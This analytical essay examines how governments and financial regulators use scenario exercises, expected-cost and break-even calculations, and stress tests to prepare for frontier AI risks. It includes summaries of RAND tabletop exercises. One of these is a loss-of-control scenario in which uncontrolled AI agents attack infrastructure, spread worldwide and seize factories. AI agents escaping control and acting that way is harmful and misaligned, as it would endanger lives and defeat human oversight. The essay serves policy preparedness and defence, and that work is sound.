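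The assessment's decision not to give a figure for AI was reasonable on the evidence available in 2024. Averaging the answers of 20 experts would have produced one easily. But if those answers had ranged from negligible to above 80 per cent, officials would have learned mostly that experts disagreed, as with the nuclear estimates. Without a figure, it is hard to compare AI with a supervolcano, which has about a 0.2 per cent chance of erupting within 30 years on the assessment's figures.

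The assessment is weaker on preparation. Its table of possible measures includes pausing AI development until safety protocols exist, keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions and retaining the ability to withdraw a harmful system. But Willis and colleagues marked AI "not applicable" for response and recovery, because they were uncertain how a catastrophe would happen and what effects it would have.

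This seems too pessimistic. The same law requires federal emergency plans to cover civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe, including how to carry out the plan if several layers of critical infrastructure are down for a long time. People would then need water and food even if nobody could explain how the AI had caused the damage.

The law also allows ten years between reports, which is reasonable for volcanoes but far too long for AI at the pace of progress METR has measured.

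### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has since explored the response to an AI catastrophe through a series of tabletop exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is commonly defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers dispute the definition. The exercises are not government exercises, although current and former officials take part.

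A session lasts two hours and usually has 10 to 16 participants. In the standard format, they play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. They discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and recommend a response, then learn how events have developed and discuss it again. RAND analysts study the notes to identify the judgements that the group's advice depended on.

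By October 2025, RAND had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, and participants had spent more than 1,400 hours in them, according to RAND researcher Rich Girven. If each session lasted two hours, that averages 13 or 14 people per session. A later web page, *RAND's "Day After" AGI Games*, puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

### A cyberattack with no known author

RAND's loss-of-control exercise begins with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government doesn't know who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, investigators confirm that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are.

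Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, found that participants' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further action, for instance around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed AI agents acting alone, they wanted China's help at once to close networks and stop the agents spreading. These responses conflict, because a president can't easily mobilise forces against a country while asking for its close cooperation.

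Participants therefore looked for steps that would be useful whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. In every session they doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown. It would first need to know which systems were in use and which were vulnerable, and then reach the companies, some of them abroad, that made and operated them.

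The participants also disagreed about what ordinary citizens should do. Some thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that citizens would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. The participants agreed only that the government should have its public messages ready.

The exercise had 50 participants in four sessions, of whom 17 were current or former American officials. One session consisted entirely of 11 current or former officials, while another had one such official and nine junior analysts among its 12 participants. Smith and colleagues also adjusted the scenario between sessions, so the four are not exact repetitions.

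Some of the findings follow from how RAND wrote the scenario. RAND withheld the attacker's identity, so participants asked for better ways to identify attackers. It also let the agents spread worldwide before anyone recognised them, which made participants likely to find current defences inadequate. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative, because participants identified it themselves. Emergency planners can use this finding even if they do not expect this particular attack.

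The exercise also produced several response and recovery measures of the kind missing from the 2024 assessment. Participants wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. In one session they asked for a secure alternative to ordinary telecommunications, which the agents might have compromised. A government could test whether it needs one, at little expense, by giving its crisis team an hour to reach 20 companies without email or mobile phones.

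### Biological misuse and a race to AGI

In the biological exercise, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups try to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and specialists.

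The participants had to decide whether to restrict the AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Restricting the models could slow useful research, but watching dangerous groups works only if the authorities know which groups to watch. The choice depended partly on whether AI made existing biological threats worse or created a new kind of threat. Participants also debated what would justify escalation against another country.

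Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is a sensible investment even for someone who doubts the scenario, because detecting an unusual illness early is useful whether the virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an AI-assisted design. The case for restricting AI models depends more on the scenario, since restrictions do nothing against a natural outbreak.

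*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions about very rapid progress. Participants first learn that China's leadership has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

The committee must decide how much of this to believe before deciding what to do. Participants who expected the first country to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about the technology's safety would give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

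The disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether the company's system can do what the company claims. Government experts could test that before or during a crisis. But people who accept the same test results may still disagree about how much national advantage to give up for safety.

### Exercises with government organisers

Public bodies have helped organise some exercises. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise on AI and national security with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. Participants came from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* called the findings preliminary but urged governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, because these were becoming more plausible and might leave little time to prepare.

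RAND Europe worked with Britain's AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila to develop three European exercises for senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members, making 45 to 60 participants in all. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), published in July, presents the results and draws on that year's *International AI Safety Report*.

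In the European scenario, criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. Later a competitor releases an equally capable model that anyone can download and that has few safeguards. The government now has much less influence, because criminals would switch to the other model if it persuaded FlowGPT's developer to restrict access.

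| Exercise | Organiser | Sessions | Participants | A central decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | RAND | 4 | 50, including 17 current or former officials | How to respond to an attack before knowing who caused it |
| Viral Uplift | RAND | 10 | 119 officials, analysts and specialists | Whether to restrict AI models or pursue those who might misuse them |
| Two Moonshots | RAND | 6 | 60 to 96, if sessions kept to the planned size | Whether to speed up American AI or seek an understanding with China |
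| European cyber misuse | RAND Europe, AISI and Mila | 3 | 45 to 60 senior officials | Whether to act against a company the government supports |

In several scenarios, a problem was that governments depended on AI companies for information about the companies' own models. In the European sessions, officials had no independent way to check the developer's risk assessment. In *Two Moonshots*, participants had to judge a company's claim while the company was asking them for help. In *Robot Insurgency*, participants thought the government might need AI companies' experts to understand the agents. Shamir and colleagues suggested that governments could use public funding and purchasing contracts to obtain more information from developers in advance.

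Participants also repeatedly wanted to have working contacts with other governments in place before a crisis. In *Robot Insurgency*, these included a private channel to China for emergencies involving uncontrolled AI. In the European sessions, officials found international negotiations too slow once the attacks had begun, and they debated whether to share intelligence only with close allies or also with possible adversaries.

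The repetition is weaker evidence than it appears, because the four exercises used variants of the same RAND method and RAND staff helped write every scenario. A government that wanted an independent check could have a different organiser run the same crisis, or give half the groups the capability they asked for and see whether their decisions improved. Smith and colleagues planned something similar, in which future participants might have a fast way to analyse an attack and identify its source.

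The European officials also spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, and afterwards they wanted thresholds agreed in advance. A health ministry might decide, for example, that an AI-related failure becomes a national emergency when it closes five emergency departments for more than six hours. Officials could debate the numbers beforehand, and the ministry would call the crisis team without another meeting once the threshold was met.

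## What the results can and cannot inform

A scenario exercise estimates how much damage would result if certain events happened and certain assumptions held. For example, a central bank might estimate that an AI-assisted attack on shared payment software would cost the economy £40 billion, assuming the supplier produces a fix within 36 hours. This estimate does not indicate how likely the attack is, and the loss could be much larger if the supplier took a week.

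### From a loss to an expected cost

The central bank needs a probability before it can turn the loss into an average cost per year:

expected annual cost = annual probability × loss

Suppose experts' estimates of the annual probability range from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The expected cost is then between £40 million and £2 billion a year. If the central bank charged banks a levy to cover it, the levy would be 50 times as large at the top of the range as at the bottom.

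A capital requirement would be even less stable. Under the one-in-200-year standard that British insurers follow, a loss with a 0.1 per cent annual chance is too rare to require any capital on its own, while one with a 5 per cent chance would count in full. The requirement would be either nothing or £40 billion, depending on which expert the central bank believed.

Experts may also disagree because some are estimating the chance of the exact events in the script, and others the chance of any event that would do similar damage by a similar route. The exact events, with a named supplier and a 36-hour repair, have almost no chance of happening. The central bank needs the second estimate and should ask for it explicitly.

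Some risk specialists think a stress scenario is of little use without a probability. In *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing* (1999), Berkowitz, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, argued that managers can't act responsibly on a scenario that may be too unlikely to matter. He wrote that stress-testing without probabilities is in "statistical purgatory", and he had heard that some firms ignored their stress tests for this reason.

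His remedy was to give each scenario a probability, subjective if necessary, and include it in the firm's ordinary risk model. If the scenario has a 1 per cent chance, a simulation of 10,000 years draws about 100 of them from the scenario and the rest from the ordinary model. The firm gets a single set of predicted losses, which it can later compare with its actual losses.

For frontier AI, however, the answer would mostly reflect the guessed probability of the scenario. Suppose the ordinary model of Harbour Bank, the invented lender from earlier sections, gives it a 0.5 per cent annual chance of losing more than £1 billion, and an AI scenario would certainly cost it more than that. The combined chance is about 0.6 per cent if the scenario has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, and about 5.5 per cent if it has a 5 per cent chance. With only four years of records, the bank could not tell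 which probability was closer to the truth.

Rebonato (2015) proposed using Bayesian nets to assign probabilities to scenarios. These are diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects and every event has a probability that depends on its causes. They can expose contradictions in an expert's estimates. For example, an expert might give the theft of a model a 2 per cent chance and an attack that requires the theft a 3 per cent chance, but the attack can't be more likely than the theft. Removing the contradiction makes the expert's guesses consistent with each other, but they may still be wrong.

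### Break-even probabilities

An authority can often decide whether to pay for a protective measure without knowing how likely the scenario is. It only has to know whether the probability is above a certain level:

break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ loss it would avert

A shared back-up payment system costs £50 million and would avert £10 billion of the £40 billion loss. It is therefore worth its cost if the scenario has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring during the period the back-up covers (£50 million divided by £10 billion).

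How long the back-up lasts can determine whether the experts' disagreement affects the decision. If it lasts ten years and the risk stays constant, an annual probability of 0.1 to 5 per cent becomes about 1 to 40 per cent over the decade. That whole range is above the break-even level of 0.5 per cent, so even the most optimistic expert should support the back-up. If it lasts only one year, the break-even level falls within the experts' range, and the decision depends on whose estimate is used.

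| Measure (invented, each considered alone) | Cost over ten years | Loss averted in the scenario | Break-even probability over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree in advance what evidence banks need before reconnecting | £5m | £2bn | 0.25% |
| Build a shared back-up payment system | £50m | £10bn | 0.5% |
| Duplicate every core banking system | £3bn | £15bn | 20% |

The first two measures are worthwhile at any probability in the experts' range, so their disagreement matters only for the third. The range was far too wide, however, to set a levy or a capital requirement.

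The averted loss is also uncertain. If the back-up has an even chance of working when banks need it, it averts £5 billion on average and the break-even probability doubles to 1 per cent, which is the bottom of the experts' range. A live test of the back-up might therefore be more useful than another estimate of how often attacks will happen.

The calculation treats a £10 billion loss as exactly 200 times as bad as a £50 million one. A government may consider it worse than that, because people who can't buy food suffer in ways that a sum of money doesn't capture, and so may choose to pay for the measure at a lower probability. The break-even probability also depends on whose losses are counted. If Harbour Bank had to buy the whole back-up itself and would save only £500 million of its own money, its break-even probability would be 10 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the economy.

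### Choices that work across several scenarios

Analysts can use robust decision-making when people can't agree on probabilities. They look for an option that gives acceptable results in all the scenarios they consider, even if it isn't the best in the one they think most likely. They then look for circumstances in which that option would fail and try to improve it.

In a smaller invented case, a group of regional banks is choosing among four options. The costs in the table include the measure and the damage that remains. An option's regret is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest option in the same scenario.

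| Option (£ million) | Quiet decade | Cloud outage | Attack on shared software | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new back-up | 0 | 600 | 2,000 | 1,650 |
| Back-up using the same software | 30 | 130 | 2,030 | 1,680 |
| Back-up using different software | 50 | 200 | 350 | 70 |
| Duplicates of all core systems | 400 | 450 | 500 | 400 |

The back-up with different software is the cheapest option in only one of the three scenarios, but in the other two it costs at most £70 million more than the cheapest. If the banks decide that any total above £400 million is unacceptable, it is the only option that stays within the limit in all three scenarios. A bank that planned only for a cloud outage would have chosen the back-up with the same software, which is useless in the attack.

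Next, the analysts look for ways their preferred option could fail. They might find that the back-up is in the same data centre as the main system, so an attack on the building would disable both and bring the banks' total cost to £2,050 million. Putting the back-up somewhere else removes this weakness but adds £10 million to the cost in every scenario.

Choosing which scenarios to include can still involve judging their probability. Suppose somebody adds a fourth scenario, in which only the duplicates would avert a loss of £20 billion. The duplicates then have by far the smallest regret. Before spending £400 million on them, the banks would have to decide whether that scenario belongs in the table, and they could hardly do so without considering how likely it is.

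### Findings that do not need a probability

Some of the most useful findings are facts about the present, which hold whether or not the scenario happens. For example, authorities studying a possible attack on payment software might find that nine out of ten banks use the same product.

An exercise can reveal shared dependencies that no single bank could see. Ten banks might name six different emergency cloud providers, and the organisers might discover that four of the six rent space in one data centre. That finding would justify a closer look at the data centre under any scenario in which it could fail. The banks could still have other shared weaknesses, because each scenario involves only some of their systems.

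*Data gaps* appear when participants can't answer a question. If three of the ten banks need a month to find out which suppliers let AI agents change their software, they would struggle to find out during an attack, when they might have an hour. This information would be useful in any scenario, like the Canadian lenders' list of addresses. Organisers should accept "we don't know" as an answer, because a confident guess would hide the gap.

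Firms' plans can be incompatible even if each is sensible. In the Bank of England's first system-wide exploratory scenario, for example, some firms counted on repo loans that they did not get. A similar conflict could arise in any event that made many firms use their plans at once, so organisers can ask firms to change their plans without knowing how likely the scenario is.

Organisers can easily check for *unclear authority* at the start of a session by asking officials from three authorities to write down separately who may order a cloud company to shut down a dangerous AI agent. If the answers differ, at least one official is mistaken about the law or the plan. The officials can settle the question in an afternoon, without having to agree on how often such agents will appear.

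An authority can also take warning signs from the steps in a scenario. In July 2026 the Bank of England found it unclear whether better AI would favour attackers or defenders, Cyprus Mail reported. Officials could monitor this by tracking how many flaws attackers exploit before firms repair them. In April the FPC judged that firms had not yet deployed AI agents in ways that posed a systemic risk, but warned that the danger could grow quickly, according to Reuters. For that risk, a sensible figure to watch would be the share of firms that let agents make payments or trades without human approval.

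Warning signs are more useful if authorities agree in advance how they will respond to them, as with the emergency thresholds that officials wanted after the European exercises. For example, an authority might reconsider whether to duplicate core systems once a quarter of firms let AI agents make payments on their own.

### Why a good result is not proof of safety

A bank can do well in an exercise because it is well prepared or because the scenario did not test its weakness. Suppose that half of 200 banks have a serious fault in their recovery plans, and that banks without the fault do well in the exercise 95 per cent of the time and banks with it 60 per cent of the time.

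| 200 invented banks | Sound | With a serious fault | Share with a serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good result | 95 | 60 | 39% |
| Poor result | 5 | 40 | 89% |

A good result lowers the chance that a bank has the fault from 50 to 39 per cent, while a poor result raises it to 89 per cent, so the supervisor learns much more from a poor result. Several good results would be more reassuring if the scenarios tested different parts of the bank, because three versions of the same attack might all miss the same fault.

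Most scenario exercises rely on what firms say they would do. A real attacker, unlike a scenario designer, has no reason to choose a route the bank has prepared for.

Firms may be confident on very little evidence. KPMG (2026) stated that more than nine in ten banking executives believed their firms could withstand a large AI disruption. Around half had run only one scenario test of such an event, and more than a quarter had run none. If both figures describe the same executives, at least 15 per cent of them were confident without any test. KPMG sells advice on such matters, but the gap between testing and confidence is large enough to take seriously.

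Reassurance based on a discussion calls for similar caution. In April 2026 the industry group CMORG declared the financial sector "prepared" for frontier AI after a meeting on Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). A meeting can confirm that firms have plans, but finding out whether the plans work requires testing them. Three weeks later, the British authorities told firms to act in five areas, so they evidently thought more work was needed.

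### How scenarios affect judgement

Officials who spend a day working through a detailed scenario may come to think it is more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this effect in July 1982 on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations.

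An invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension, because every case of both is also a case of suspension. Yet the forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very high answers) was 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14 per cent for the statement that mentioned only the suspension. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one of the statements, so the forecasters could not have misread "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

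This seems to happen partly because the details are causally linked. In another of the pair's experiments, 58 per cent of 115 students thought a man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack at all. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29 per cent of 90 students made the equivalent mistake. Scenario designers link events causally on purpose, so their scenarios may be persuasive for the same reason. An organiser who wants a probability should ask for it before participants read the story, or ask how likely the outcome is by any route, not just the one in the story.

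Scenarios might still correct overconfidence in forecasts. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report that when people give a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the true figure, the range contains it only about half the time. They found information technology professionals and students about equally overconfident, so inviting experts doesn't solve the problem.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, studied whether scenarios widen the ranges people give for uncertain figures. MBA students chose a strategic issue and gave ranges for figures such as profit margin or market share. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges. For example, a student might have changed an expected margin of 8 to 12 per cent to one of 5 to 15 per cent. Schoemaker saw scenarios as a way to use one bias against another, because a vivid story makes people take seriously a future they would otherwise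 dismiss.

A later experiment had the opposite result. Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology students in 1996 for forecasts covering five decades, on subjects such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group that had read none. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) suggested that the results might differ because Schoemaker had no control group, or because his students knew more about their subjects.

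Phadnis and colleagues ran experiments with people who plan or use American freight transport, including company executives and government planners. In each of three day-long workshops, the experts first gave their views on long-term investments such as roads and ports. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios set 30 years ahead, with 10 to 15 experts per scenario. The experts voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in their own scenario, then heard about the other scenarios.

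| | First workshop | Second workshop | Third workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | State transport department | Ocean port | Federal transport agency |
| Subject | 16 investments | 15 investments | Ways to fund 13 types of infrastructure |
| Before-and-after judgements compared | 343 | 285 | 351 |
| Result after several scenarios | 55% changed; no significant overall shift in confidence | 69% changed; average confidence stayed at 81% | Support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% |

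The experts changed their minds often, but as a group they became neither more nor less confident. The direction of the changes depended on the scenario. In the second workshop, after experts had worked with just one scenario, 63 per cent of the changed judgements were more favourable when the investment was useful in that scenario, and 69 per cent were less favourable when it was wasteful. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37 per cent of their judgements, compared with 71 per cent overall.

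The workshop results suggest that if an authority shows officials only one AI scenario, they may come to favour whatever would help in that future. But the workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might also have changed people's minds. The same experts also decided which investments were useful in a scenario and then judged those investments again, so some agreement between the two judgements is unsurprising.

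The shift towards flexible options in the third workshop is more encouraging, although half the recommendations still favoured the least flexible option. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) reports a related result from an experiment with a comparison group. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those with scenarios more often chose a strategy that performed well across the whole range of uncertainty.

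The wording of an exercise also affects the answers people give. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people gave extreme low and high values for future outcomes, such as British deaths from further waves of coronavirus. One group gave extremes they considered still "probable", another gave "plausible" ones and a third gave "surprising" ones. The first two groups gave similar values, while the third gave more extreme ones.

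Financial authorities usually ask for scenarios that are "severe but plausible". If designers read "plausible" as "probable", they may leave out the unfamiliar AI events the exercise was supposed to explore. An authority could first ask for surprising outcomes, then check whether each could credibly come about. This check is essential because more extreme answers aren't necessarily more accurate.

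Asking participants to write down probabilities would not reliably correct overconfidence. In ten studies on sports results and other people's preferences, Hu (2022) found that asking people to spread probabilities over the possible outcomes usually made them more overconfident, apparently by reinforcing what they already believed. Adding more scenarios can have a similar drawback. In the experiments in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, people who considered several explanations were more willing to delay action and look for information, but some also felt they needed no more data because they already had several good explanations.

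### Whether exercises improve later performance

There is little evidence that exercises lead to better decisions in a real crisis, and the closest research is about company planning. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 field study in which firms that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but they point out that successful firms may simply be more likely to do such planning. They also cite a 2013 experiment in which students who used scenarios rated their own decisions as better, but people can think a decision is better when it isn't.

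The same problem of cause and effect would arise with cyberattacks. Suppose banks that hold crisis exercises take 30 hours on average to restore payments, and banks that don't hold them take 50. If the first group also spends twice as much on back-up systems, the 20-hour difference could come entirely from those systems rather than from the exercises.

A fairer test would randomly assign 20 of 40 crisis teams to an exercise in March. In September, all 40 would face a simulated attack that none had seen before, and assessors who didn't know which teams had practised would score them. The attack would need to be new because a team may do better on a repeated one just by remembering it. The six-month gap matters too, since Phadnis and colleagues noted that nobody knew how long the effects of a scenario exercise last. Even this test would measure performance in a simulation, where no customer's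 payments are at risk.

There is better evidence that exercises change preparations. The Bank of England's 2022 cyber test led its Financial Policy Committee to revise its impact tolerance for payments, and the climate and system-wide exercises affected supervision and later tests. Such changes reduce harm only if they address the weakness that matters in the next crisis.

Until a real crisis tests their preparations, authorities can at least check whether firms have fixed the faults found in exercises. If an exercise reveals 40 faults and firms report a year later that they have corrected 30, the organisers can test those 30 again. If six still fail, the authority would know that firms had overstated their progress and which six faults to ask about first.

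## Whether results should lead to capital or other requirements

Suppose an exercise shows that Harbour Bank would take six days to restore wage payments after an AI-assisted attack. The authority could tell the bank privately and do nothing more, order it to build a stand-in system, or make it hold more capital. There are four main reasons to keep exploratory results separate from binding requirements, and they are stronger against capital requirements than against orders to make repairs.

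### The case for separation

*Nobody can calibrate the losses.* In the invented attack on shared payment software, the expected cost was anywhere between £40 million and £2 billion a year. Even a figure chosen to limit the error, about £280 million, could be seven times too high or too low. Critics can fairly object that supervisors set capital by rough judgement all the time, and that a rough charge may be better than none, but the estimates in an ordinary test are closer together. If a recession would cost Harbour Bank £5 billion to £7 billion, supervisors can choose £6 billion and be wrong by at most a fifth.

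An authority can justify some requirements even when losses are uncertain. The shared back-up system was worth its cost at every probability in the experts' range, so an authority could require it before the experts agreed on a probability.

*Firms are more candid when the results carry no penalty.* Harbour Bank might believe it needs 40 to 90 hours to recover. If the pass mark is 48 hours, it has a reason to report 47, and nobody could prove it lied. Without a pass mark, it has less to lose by reporting the whole range. Penalties could also discourage firms from taking part, since the Bank of England's operational stress tests and its private-markets exercise are voluntary.

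Removing the penalty does not make firms' answers accurate, though. The British climate exercise carried no penalty, yet the Bank's staff thought insurers might have greatly underestimated their losses. Firms may also put little effort into an exercise without consequences. Supervisors can already demand information and check some of it with live tests.

The insurers may have reported low figures because modelling was difficult rather than to conceal anything, but a penalty would have given them another reason to keep the figures low. Live tests can't show whether a bank would cut its links to a rival in trouble, so the authority depends on the bank to answer that question frankly.

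*Capital does not restore a failed service.* An extra requirement of 0.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets would oblige Harbour Bank to hold another £500 million, but the wages would still be late. If that money costs 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, the bank pays £25 million a year, or £250 million over ten years, which is five times the price of the shared back-up.

An authority that wants a bank to make repairs can order them directly, though a capital charge could also encourage them, especially if it fell once the repairs were made. Capital also reassures depositors during a long outage, but the bank already has general buffers for that. The argument for keeping scenario results separate from capital requirements is much weaker for a collapse in AI investment, because banks would lose money on loans and shares, and capital absorbs such losses. The Bank can include that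 shock in its ordinary capital test and leave its exploratory exercises as they are.

*Early rules may lock in the wrong practice.* Suppose that in 2024 an authority had required banks to install every urgent software fix within 14 days. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) warns that frontier models now help attackers turn a newly published fix into a working attack within hours. A bank following the 14-day rule could now be exposed for almost two weeks.

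Rules can avoid much of this problem by setting an outcome, such as paying wages within 48 hours, and letting banks choose the method. Britain's operational resilience rules largely work this way. But an outcome rule can also discourage a good decision. A&O Shearman points out that a firm may have to take systems offline to contain an attack, which may push a service beyond its impact tolerance. A bank afraid of missing a strict deadline might leave the intruder in its systems for longer. An authority could use an exercise to look for such side effects before making the deadline binding.

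### When no requirement is also a choice

If an authority decides not to add £500 million to Harbour Bank's capital requirement because nobody knows the right figure, it has in effect set the addition at zero. Uncertainty alone gives no reason to think zero is closer to the right figure. If zero is too low, customers and taxpayers may bear losses that shareholders would otherwise have absorbed.

The usual argument against requiring AI-specific capital is that banks have some protection without it. Their general buffers absorb losses from any cause, and they must already follow rules on operational resilience. Extra capital can also make loans more expensive.

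That defence is reasonable for capital but weaker for measures that protect many firms at once. The shared back-up had a break-even probability of 0.5 per cent for the whole economy, but 10 per cent for Harbour Bank if it paid alone. If everyone put the chance of the attack at 5 per cent, the back-up would be worth building for the economy, but the bank would have no financial reason to build it alone. An authority that leaves the decision to individual banks should explain why it expects them to pay, or why it thinks the system can do without the back-up.

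### The Treasury Committee's "wait and see" charge

On 20 January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, published a report on AI in financial services. The committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm.

The committee called on the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reported that the committee also wanted FCA guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said, "I do not feel confident that our financial system is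 prepared" for a major AI-related incident. The committee could recommend these steps but could not impose them.

The committee's other main recommendation was that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers under Britain's critical third parties regime by the end of 2026. The regime lets regulators oversee a technology company whose failure would threaten financial stability, but only after the Treasury has designated it. The Treasury designated no companies in the regime's first year.

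Breeden rejected the "wait and see" charge in her letter of 1 April. As evidence of earlier work, she cited a 2022 paper on how existing rules apply to AI, principles published in 2023 for managing model risk, and an AI consortium that the Bank and the FCA had set up in May 2025 to gather outside views. The PRA had also made AI adoption one of its supervisory priorities for 2026.

But Breeden agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable for AI. The Bank was already analysing market scenarios and was working to include AI in its cyber and operational tests. She wrote that the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified", without specifying what would justify action.

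When the committee published the replies on 16 April, Hillier was pleased that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury" over suppliers, CNA reported. The Treasury had replied that existing rules already required firms to manage technology risks, and that it expected to make its first designation decisions that year (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). Hillier also cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how fast AI was moving and called for a "proactive approach", according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. In July, Bailey told her he expected the first designations within days.

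The committee and the Bank both thought AI could threaten financial stability, wanted authorities to use scenarios, and supported oversight of critical suppliers. In its recommendation on stress tests, the committee focused on readiness and did not ask for higher capital requirements. They disagreed mainly about whether the Bank was doing enough, quickly enough.

The committee had a point, because much of the work Breeden listed was monitoring, discussion and general principles. The frontier AI scenario in the 2027 operational stress test will meet only part of the committee's request, because the test is about interrupted services and the committee had asked specifically about market shocks.

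### Influence without a new rule

An exercise can change what banks spend even if no rule follows. If a supervisor learns that several banks keep their back-up copies on the same network as their main systems, she can ask every bank about this at its next meeting. Few banks with the problem will want to still have it when she asks again. If the question later appears in published guidance, banks that did not take part in the exercise will also have to consider it.

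UK authorities have moved towards expecting firms to be able to rebuild systems from nothing. Bailey wrote in July, in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), that the Bank was considering whether to expect stronger recovery options for the most important services. On 19 November, the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published draft guidance on cyber risk. According to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026), firms would have to be able, under the draft, to rebuild critical systems without relying on back-ups that attackers may have damaged.

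An option that the Bank was considering in July became a draft expectation in November. It is unclear how much scenario exercises contributed, because the regulators also drew on real incidents, supervisory experience and existing standards.

The consultation on the guidance is open until 26 February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) reports that the proposals clarify existing requirements and create no new rules. But the regulators expect firms to review their arrangements and fix any gaps, and the PRA plans to give cyber and operational resilience materially more weight in its supervision. LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow* (2026) quotes Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, as saying "Our response shouldn't always be more rules."

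Guidance can feel much like a rule to the person in charge. A&O Shearman expects the document to influence how supervisors judge whether senior managers took reasonable steps to protect their firms. Suppose Harbour Bank's head of technology turns down a £20 million rebuilding facility, and an attack then destroys the back-ups. Even if no rule mentions such a facility, she will have to explain why she thought the bank didn't need it.

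The regulators put their advice on AI in a separate paper of "effective practices", which sets no supervisory expectations and which they intend to update periodically. This is a sensible way to avoid making early practices permanent. Firms may still treat such papers as a sign of future requirements. After the FCA and the Bank published material on frontier AI in September, a compliance manager quoted by Mondaq warned firms to prepare for the time "when supervisory expectations harden". Compliance advisers have a commercial reason to say this, but the November draft suggests that the warning was reasonable.

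Awareness of a danger can also change firms' priorities before any guidance appears. In the 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA, 64 per cent of respondents said frontier AI had increased management attention to finding and repairing software flaws more than to any other area of cyber resilience.

However, indirect influence can make firms less candid. If Harbour Bank admits that it needs six days to recover, and its supervisor then cites new guidance to demand recovery within two, the bank will be more guarded about what it discloses in the next exercise. Authorities can reduce this problem by applying the guidance equally to firms that did not take part, and by giving participants time to fix the faults they disclosed.

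Guidance can also receive less scrutiny than a rule. The regulators welcome comments on the AI paper but are formally consulting only on the main document. If supervisors begin to use the AI paper as a standard, they should formally consult on it too.

### Lower capital requirements amid greater AI risk

On 26 November the Bank of England announced lower capital requirements for large banks in the same report that warned of growing risks from AI. The change came from a review of bank capital that was separate from the AI exercises and had started with the lower benchmark of December 2025.

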